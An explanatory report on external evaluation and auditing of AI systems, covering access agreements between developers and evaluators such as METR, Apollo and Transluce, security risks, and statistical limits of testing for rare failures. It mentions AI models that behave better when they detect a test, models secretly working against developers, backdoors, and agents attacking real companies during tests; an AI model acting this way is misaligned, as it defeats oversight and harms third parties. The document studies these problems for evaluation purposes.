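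As long as participation is voluntary, openness is also a competitive risk. A company that admits evaluators may face bad publicity or lawsuits that a more secretive rival avoids. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think the benefits substantially outweigh the drawbacks, although they don't estimate the total of either.

Under their proposal for escalation, a named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body. They want agreements eventually to let evaluators take the most serious cases to a government body if the company fails to act, but they leave this out of their starting recommendations because it might make developers less willing to take part. Until agreements allow this, the agreed procedure would end with the company's own oversight bodies, and evaluators who thought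 the response inadequate would have to rely on their public reports or on whistleblowing laws.

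## The case for limited access

Some auditors and the companies that build the most capable models defend limits on what outside evaluators can see. The auditors think they can learn what they need from a system's results. The companies have begun to give evaluators much more access, but they want to decide how far that access goes and what the evaluators can publish.

### Judging a system by its results

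Cathy O'Neil, who runs a company that audits algorithms, replied to Casper and colleagues in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She called all five of their claims about weaknesses in black-box audits wrong, but she accepted three of them and denied that they matter.

Casper and colleagues argue that testers who can't see how a system works have to rely on rules of thumb to decide which inputs to try. O'Neil replies that she uses all the historical data she can get, rather than inventing inputs. That data shows how the system treated real people. An auditor hired by a shop could do the same with a refund agent. Suppose the agent paid 95% of 2,000 valid claims written in English and 85% of 400 valid claims written in Polish. The gap is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±3.6, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The auditor would have found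 a serious fault without seeing the model's weights.

O'Neil uses "black box" more broadly than Casper and colleagues do, because she also gets records from companies that cooperate or from regulators who require them. Such records are outside-the-box information. Her argument therefore shows that an auditor can often work without the model's internals but still needs the company's help or a regulator's backing. A model that nobody has used yet has no such records, and records cover only what has already happened, so they wouldn't reveal a backdoor until someone had used it.

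One reader of her post worried that historical data can mislead. If Polish-speaking customers bought more goods the shop doesn't take back, a simple count of refusals would make the agent look biased even though it was following the policy. Comparing only valid claims avoids this problem, but someone has to decide which claims were valid.

O'Neil agrees that black-box auditors can't study a system's parts separately. She thinks they don't need to, because an audit should establish whether something is going wrong and leave finding the cause to the people who fix it. Her example is an algorithm from the health company Optum that treated Black patients badly. Her argument is persuasive when the harm shows up in the results, but less so for safeguards such as a chatbot's filters, where the auditor wants to know what would happen if they failed.

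Casper and colleagues also warn that a system can pass tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is flawed. O'Neil doesn't mind how the system reasons if it passes consistently, preferably on several different tests. Past results are a good guide while new cases resemble old ones. Someone has to notice when they no longer do, and a reply under her post recommends constant monitoring "because things change in weird ways". A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it is a harder problem. Records of ordinary use offer some protection because they come from customers rather than testers.

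In her last two replies, she accepts that black-box methods explain a system's decisions unreliably, but thinks explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense anyway. She also accepts that black-box audits give engineers little help with repairs, but argues that an auditor paid for repairs would have a reason to find faults, or to report only the ones that could be fixed.

O'Neil's case is strongest for systems that already make decisions about many people and fail often enough for an auditor to count the failures. That includes much of everyday reliability. The case is weak for an unreleased model that might do something disastrous once.

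### What developers fear

The leading developers don't claim that results are enough. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture. Lama Ahmad, who leads frontier assurance work at OpenAI, called her company's access "deep" in a post quoted by NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But deeper access also creates risks, which developers cite when they limit it.

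The most serious risk is theft of the model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back. Attackers can also gain access through an honest evaluator. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and had later probed its public-facing systems. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. The theft of a key to an unreleased model would have been much worse.

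Companies also fear that evaluators working on their premises could take trade secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The concern is reasonable because the same few organisations evaluate several competing developers. A useful training technique may be simple enough to remember, so confiscating laptops wouldn't stop it from leaking. Removing the secrets and leaving the safety evidence doesn't always work either. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters, in a story NDTV carried as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, that the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks.

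Finally, a test can cause harm. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* notes that AI agents attacked real companies during tests in 2026. Testing whether an agent can hack requires giving it hacking tools and often removing its safeguards. If the practice network has an unnoticed connection to the internet, the agent may attack someone else's computers. A developer that sends such a model to an outside laboratory has to trust the laboratory to isolate it. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* recounts that the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, so keeping outsiders away would not have prevented that attack. The incidents support strictly isolating all such tests, whoever runs them, more than they support limiting outside access.

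### Ways to reduce the risk

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, try to replace general worries about security with a list of specific ones. They wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, after consulting 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. Google supported the project. They identify seven risks:

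| Risk | What could happen |
| --- | --- |
| Model theft | Someone copies the model |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone uses what the access reveals to rebuild the model's abilities elsewhere |
| Model manipulation | Someone tampers with the model |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone learns how to get round the safeguards |
| Accidental exposure | An evaluator or developer leaks something by mistake |
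| Credential compromise | Someone steals an evaluator's passwords or keys |
| Access persistence | An evaluator's access stays open after the work ends |

Their matrix gives a severity rating for each of these risks under six types of access, which range from querying the model to reaching its internals, its training data and the computers it runs on. The developer and the evaluator can then choose safeguards for the access that a particular test needs. Hurel and colleagues classify the safeguards as technical, procedural or contractual and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both.

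If an evaluator needs a model's activations for one week, the developer could follow the report's general principles and create an account that gives access only to the activations, expires after seven days, and lets the evaluator take away summaries but no raw data. The developer would not need to refuse out of concern for its training data, since the account wouldn't reach that data. This is the main attraction of the matrix, but its ratings are only indicative because they come from expert judgement, not counts of actual breaches.

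On-site work is a simpler remedy. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitors its agents, an exercise separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. CNA reports that the researchers worked under escort and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. These precautions make it hard to take files out of the building, but they don't stop researchers from remembering what they saw.

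Developers can also restrict what the public sees instead of what the evaluator sees. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined several developers' most capable internal models, including the models' full written reasoning. It wrote each company a private report, asked which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote the public report. This lets evaluators see more than they could publish, but readers have to take some of the conclusions on trust.

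All these remedies protect the developer. On-site work can expose the evaluator's hidden questions, because the company may be able to see tests that run on its computers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring Mutual Privacy Is Necessary for Effective External Evaluation of Proprietary AI Systems*, call the protection of both sides "mutual privacy". They argue that current arrangements neglect the evaluator's side in particular, and look to cryptography and specialised hardware for solutions.

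One approach uses a sealed area inside a computer chip. The developer loads an encrypted model into it, and the evaluator loads encrypted questions. The chip decrypts both there, runs the test and releases only what the two sides have agreed to, such as a score. It also signs a record of the software it ran, which makes it hard for the developer to substitute a different model.

This works for a benchmark that a program can score. It works less well for an evaluator who needs to read the failed attempts, because those can reveal both the questions and something about the model. It can't replace an interview with an engineer. The trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used only small systems, so for now evaluators of the largest models mostly depend on promises, such as those in the EU Code.

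### Anthropic's three tiers

The first large agreement came after a dispute about publication. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day, and a person familiar with the talks said the company had recently become more open.

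According to NDTV, Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them publicly. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and access much like an employee's.

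METR was the only evaluator in the top tier when Anthropic announced the scheme. Six of its staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the risks of misaligned AI. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed.

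The ban on customer data is easy to defend on privacy grounds, but it rules out the kind of audit O'Neil recommends. METR can study how Anthropic manages a dangerous model, but it can't check a year of real conversations to see how often Claude misled customers. A shop that uses Claude could give an auditor its own records, but those would cover only its own customers.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that big banks get whole teams of inspectors, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. The comparison is also weak because a bank can't ask its regulator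 to leave, whereas METR works at Anthropic under a voluntary agreement.

### What redaction can remove

A report METR published on 5 November shows how much a right to redact can matter. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic had let METR study internal data and interview staff to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. McCandlish describes this project as separate from the embedded programme. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

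According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they should. For example, METR reported no sign of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident of this. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles. An outside expert who disagreed with METR would have very little to examine.

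McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the dangers METR was studying. The safety argument is plausible, because the report was about what makes AI research faster. But Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public, and the redactions also protect its business. Outsiders cannot tell how far each motive explains a particular redaction.

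### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI said the assessors would see some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each assessor has a different task. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of what OpenAI and the assessors published about the arrangements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

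Apollo will examine four claims about models secretly working against their developers: that training didn't encourage this, that demanding tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will review whether OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

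Goodfire, by contrast, will analyse the internals of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. By O'Neil's standard, Goodfire would be an engineer and not an auditor, however useful its work turns out to be.

The terms also differ widely. Those below come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and the accounts already mentioned:

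| Agreement | Team and duration | What is off limits | Contact with staff | Redaction and publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and METR | Six people; no end date reported | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people for four months | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods, plus material withheld for security, technical or intellectual property reasons | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
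| OpenAI and METR | Not reported | In the first phase, anything outside one training run | Not reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Team size not reported; six weeks from early December | Anything beyond a handful of models and selected tests and records, unless OpenAI approves more | Researchers OpenAI approves in advance, according to Mother Jones | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
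| OpenAI and Goodfire | Not reported | Not reported | Works with OpenAI's researchers; terms not reported | Will publish some findings as the work progresses |

Apollo's rules on conversations are unusually strict. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An employee might want to tell them, for example, that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, but may keep quiet knowing that the company will hear about the conversation.

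Even if an approved employee tells Apollo about the gap, Apollo can publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. There is a reasonable case for asking for confirmation, because an informal remark may be wrong, but this gives OpenAI influence over the evidence that documents are least likely to contain.

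The largest restriction on Transluce is that it can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish the results. The full report will still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has formal responsibility for oversight. Transluce can also take disagreements about access or redactions to that committee. It plans to publish a list of what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which should help readers judge how much the limits affected its work.

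These terms are more open in one respect than those of the summer exercise at OpenAI, because Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions. In the summer exercise, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, and they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

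In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the November agreements fall well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Von Arx values these interviews because employees can point out what outsiders are missing. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

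Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI approves many of the evaluators and can decide which staff they meet. It also found a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that independent researchers should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

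OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can use a process to get official statements about things they learn informally. Ahmad said the company was giving access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

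The critics are right that the pilots don't fulfil Altman's pledge. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and OpenAI, in its reply, defends the pilots as a beginning but doesn't show that they meet Altman's description. Apollo Research had argued on 29 September that meaningful external testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later it accepted much less and called the pilot an ambitious first step. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the agreements, because nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but still insist that they don't fulfil the pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge.

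Whether narrower access is good enough depends on the claim. Transluce needs only a few convincing examples to show that an internal test misses some kinds of deception, and it might find them in a small selection of records. Apollo's claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use is much harder to support from a selection, because a single attempt anywhere would disprove it. If five attempts were scattered at random through the logs, an evaluator who saw a random 10% of the logs would have a 59% chance of missing all five, even if they were easy to recognise. With a random half of the logs, the chance would fall to about 3%. If the company chose which logs to show, nobody could calculate the chance.

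By late November, METR's list of updates included no report described as coming from its new embedded agreements with either company. Transluce was due to start work at OpenAI in early December. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details.

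## The case that testing cannot establish reliability

The failures that matter most in a hospital or a power station are rare, so a test of practical length may finish without encountering one, even if the evaluators have complete access to the company. Sceptics conclude that no test programme, whoever runs it, can show that a system is dependable enough for high-stakes use.

### The rule of three

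Suppose an AI system that checks drug doses handles n test cases without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small failure rates ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

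p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 cases can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that such a trial doesn't prove the treatment harmless, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm.

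| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures at that rate, with 10 million uses a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 100,000 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 a day |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 every 100 days |

A test of 300,000 cases is far larger than most benchmarks, yet a popular service that only just met the standard would still fail about 100 times a day. The test is also hard to pass. A system that fails once in 100,000 cases on average has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 without a failure, and a system that fails a tenth as often would still fail the test about a quarter of the time. A tester who decides in advance to allow one failure needs about 474,000 cases.

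With enough computing power, testers can run many copies of an AI system at once. If each case takes an agent two hours, 1,000 copies could finish 300,000 cases in 25 days. But somebody has to judge the results, which takes 5,000 hours at one minute per case. A large developer could afford this for a target failure rate of 1 in 100,000, but nobody could do it for a target of 1 in a billion.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If a developer generates 300,000 cases by changing the names in 3,000 originals, they provide far less evidence than 300,000 independent cases would. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, even a very long run without failures may reveal little about how it behaves with customers.

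### The argument in aviation

The classic form of the argument comes from two 1993 papers on safety-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, it would run for 10 billion hours before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies continuously would wait about 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

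*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows why aviation needs a target as strict as one failure in a billion hours for a critical system. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure of that system in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could save time by fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating from the improvement. On the trend they fitted to data from an experimental program, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while the total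 testing time rose nearly twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which only further testing would expose.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how confident a person with no prior opinion of a program should be after seeing it run without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, the person should give it a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure. Even odds of running a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, unless the person has good reason to trust the program before the test begins.

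Cheaper computing has since made very long simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test software works properly and judges the answers correctly. These doubts also apply to AI, because a model that judges another model's answers may make far more than one mistake in 100,000, and those mistakes could hide the failures the test is meant to find.

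They also reject the common belief that they set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the 114 years of testing with 10,000 copies fall to about 16 months with one copy. Testing is practical for modest targets even without this exception. A shop that wants its refund agent to fail less than once in 1,000 requests needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

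### Why AI is harder

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can perform very differently at two sites. An AI system's environment includes its users, who can change their behaviour suddenly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that shifts in use, deliberate or accidental, can make rare failures much more common.

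Some users search for failures on purpose, so *SCARCE* (2026) examines how often a system would break its safety rules if a given fraction of its users were hostile. Suppose one in a million ordinary requests causes a failure, compared with one in 100 hostile requests. If one request in 1,000 is hostile, the overall failure rate is about 11 in a million, eleven times the rate for ordinary requests. A test made up only of ordinary requests would not reveal this difference, however long it ran. Hostile users also learn from each other. If a customer posts a message online that tricks a refund agent, others can copy it, and a one-in-a-million failure can start happening daily.

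Developers may also update a product faster than anyone can test it. An auditor who can run 10,000 cases a day would need 30 days to run a test of 300,000. If the developer changes the model or its instructions every two weeks, the auditor will never have a result for the current version.

Agents add another difficulty because they can try again. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study dangerous tasks that an agent must complete in stages, where success is the outcome testers fear. They reanalysed a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, who started two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models separately at each of four stages. The models failed all ten attempts at each stage.

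The conclusion we can draw from this record depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a mistake. If every mistake sends it back to the beginning, we can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 185 attempts at individual stages. If it keeps its progress, we can make the same claim for only 10 attempts, because it no longer needs four successes in a row. An agent that saves its files as it works is closer to the second case. Both figures assume that the agent does no better at any stage in real use than it did from the evaluators' prepared starting points, and the evaluators did not check this assumption.

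### When a pass lends too much credibility

An institution that can't get the evidence it needs may accept weaker evidence instead. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini made this charge against DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software. In their paraphrase, regulators require a very low failure rate, but because nobody can prove it, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". They admit that some people called this a caricature, and complain that others used their own argument to defend the standard, saying that regulators were right not to ask for proof that nobody could supply.

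They found a similar gap in IEC 61508, an international safety standard that recommends stricter engineering practices for more critical software. Engineers who rely on it had not agreed on what following those practices proves about a finished system. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that part of the standard acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability by statistical testing.

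*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) collects related criticisms of AI audits. It cites research by Raji and colleagues on early audits that companies called external, although the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block negative results. It also cites Becerra Sandoval and Jing, who argue that such conditions favour quick numerical tests over slower studies of how people and systems affect each other.

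An audit can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Suppose an auditor finds no dangerous errors in 500 tests of the dose checker. A hospital sees the words "independently audited" and stops asking a pharmacist to review each prescription. The audit would then have made patients less safe, because by the rule of three, the system could still make a dangerous error in 0.6% of cases, or six times daily in a hospital that writes 1,000 prescriptions a day.

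The criticisms that Ziosi and colleagues collect explain how weak audits arise, but not how often customers trust them too much. Without an audit, the hospital might have believed the developer's advertising instead. An auditor can also reduce the risk of misplaced trust by stating the highest failure rate consistent with the results, which is harder to mistake for a guarantee than the word "passed".

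### Estimating rare failures from smaller samples

The rule of three uses only whether each trial ended in failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gets more information by measuring how likely each request is to cause a failure. A model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once, so a single attempt would probably make the request look harmless. The researchers fit a line to the way risk rises among the ten riskiest requests in a small test, then extend it to estimate how risky the worst request in a much larger set would be.

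When researchers used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of trouble but too rough to certify a system, since the true risk could be 1 in 10,000 when the forecast is 1 in 100,000. The researchers tested forecasts for at most a thousandfold increase in requests, and they assumed that the requests came from the same source and that attackers didn't adapt.

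Another approach is importance sampling, in which the tester alters the model so that it fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to produce each failure, and 20 of its 1,000 runs fail. Each failure counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the original model's estimated failure rate is 2 in 100,000.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues used this method to estimate the probability of events as rare as one in a billion (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz estimated failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000 using around 1,000 labelled runs and a scan that needed no labels (*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, 2026). Direct testing can take hundreds of thousands of runs.

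These savings are large, but they rest on extra assumptions. The estimate will be too low unless the altered model produces every important kind of failure more often. Yang and colleagues' method also requires the model's weights, which most outside evaluators don't have, and it estimates the risk for one fixed input rather than for everything users might ask. They tested it on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. For the rarest events they tested on the smaller model, the error that covered 95% of repeated estimates averaged about a factor of 16.

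### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, supported by several kinds of evidence. For the dose checker, the evidence might include test results, the developer's record with earlier products, a filter that blocks doses above a fixed maximum, and a pharmacist who reviews each prescription.

Combining safeguards can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. If the pharmacist catches 99% of dangerous errors, the AI system can make one such error in every 1,000 cases and the two together will still let through only one in 100,000. Showing that the AI system meets its part of the target takes 3,000 trials without a dangerous error, instead of 300,000.

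This calculation works only if the pharmacist is as good at catching the AI system's mistakes as other mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, so that one program could catch another's errors. The combination was more reliable than a single program, but much less reliable than it would have been if the programs had failed independently, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. If the pharmacist catches only 80% of the AI system's dangerous errors, one in 5,000 prescriptions will be wrong.

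A developer's good record is only limited evidence that its next system will be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a developer's methods have succeeded n times out of n, someone with no earlier opinion should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or about 92%. Suppose a successful system fails once in a million cases and an unsuccessful one fails once in 10,000. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the chance that the system is the worse one falls from 8% to about 3%. But the worse system fails 100 times as often, so this 3% chance still adds more to the expected number of failures than the 97% chance that the system is the better one.

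AI developers have even less evidence to rely on because many of their safeguards are new, and Ziosi and colleagues note that some have no sustained record in real use. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini still wanted engineers to argue explicitly about probabilities, because doing so can show that there is too little evidence for confidence. Society can then decide whether to use the system anyway, accept a less demanding target or do without it. A safety case can't supply the missing evidence, but it can stop people from using a technical certificate to hide that decision.

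### Monitoring and findings that expire

Monitoring a system after release removes the need to imitate real use. A service with 10 million uses a day reaches 300,000 in about 43 minutes, and at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 it will probably have failed several times by then. However, real people suffer these failures, which may be acceptable if the result is a late refund but not if it is a fatal dose.

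Failures can also be counted only if someone notices them. If monitors detect only one in ten, a period with no detected failures supports an upper limit of 30/n instead of 3/n. Drug regulators face a similar problem because doctors and patients report side effects voluntarily. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that official guidance advises against using the number of such reports to calculate how common a side effect is. Public databases of AI incidents also rely on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues add that developers disclose little about how people use their models. Outsiders therefore often know neither the number of failures nor the number of uses.

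A cautious hospital could expand in steps, first letting the system check 1,000 prescriptions while a pharmacist reviews every one, then doubling the total after each step without a failure. By Littlewood and Strigini's estimate, each doubling would still have an even chance of producing the first failure. Gradual release therefore works best while a person can catch that failure before it does harm.

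Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse when the system changes. This is a good answer to the charge of unearned credibility, since nobody can properly cite an expired finding. It doesn't solve the statistical problem, because a strict auditor would have to count failure-free trials from zero after each change.

After a small update, an auditor might reuse some of the old evidence, as engineers do when they improve conventional machines in small steps. But Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and a short change to an agent's instructions can affect everything it does. If every change invalidates the audit, the system will often lack a valid one, but if only large changes do, customers may rely on an audit that no longer describes the system.

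## Whether independence changes the findings

Supporters of outside evaluation claim that outsiders find problems developers miss, and that outsiders' findings are worse when the developer chooses or pays the evaluators. Both claims can be tested. A clean test would give the developer and several outside teams the same version of a system and the same tasks, and would randomly assign who pays each team. Nobody seems to have run such a test on AI. The evidence consists mostly of comparisons in which several things differ at once, plus one experiment on factory pollution in India.

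### A hospital checks its supplier's figures

Epic, which sells medical records software to many American hospitals, supplied a model that scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

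Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital at the University of Michigan and reported an AUC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold they studied, the model caught 843 of these cases and missed about two-thirds. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 12% of those stays involved sepsis. Of the patients it caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, and an alert could have helped these patients most.

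Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model to the hospital, which it expects customers to do before relying on the model. Tuning might have produced a better alert threshold, but it wouldn't have changed the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. Epic and the researchers had also counted sepsis cases differently and used different patients.

Timing also explains some of the gap. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), by another Michigan team, tested the model on about 77,000 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.87, higher than Epic's figure, with scores from the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 with only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model was partly picking up signs that doctors already suspected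 sepsis, so Epic's figures could have been accurate and still misled a hospital that wanted an early warning.

The outside evaluators therefore contributed mainly by asking a question closer to the one a customer would ask, which they could do because they had the hospital's records and knew how doctors work. They were also a second party in NIST's terms, since their hospital was a customer, and customers have good reason to want the truth about a product they use.

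A model may do worse in a new place for reasons other than the evaluator's independence. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that read medical images. Of these, 70 performed worse on images from outside the original dataset, and about a quarter did much worse. In most cases, the same research team reported both results. A developer that honestly tests its model at a second hospital will often see a similar drop, so a lower score from an outsider isn't by itself evidence of the developer's bias.

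### Two scores for o3

A similar problem arose with OpenAI's model o3. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it said the model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Within days, Epoch tested the released version, which solved about 10% of the problems.

Chance doesn't explain the 15-point gap between OpenAI's figure and Epoch's. OpenAI's figure came from 180 problems and Epoch's from 290. Treating these as separate samples gives a margin of error of about ±7 points on the difference.

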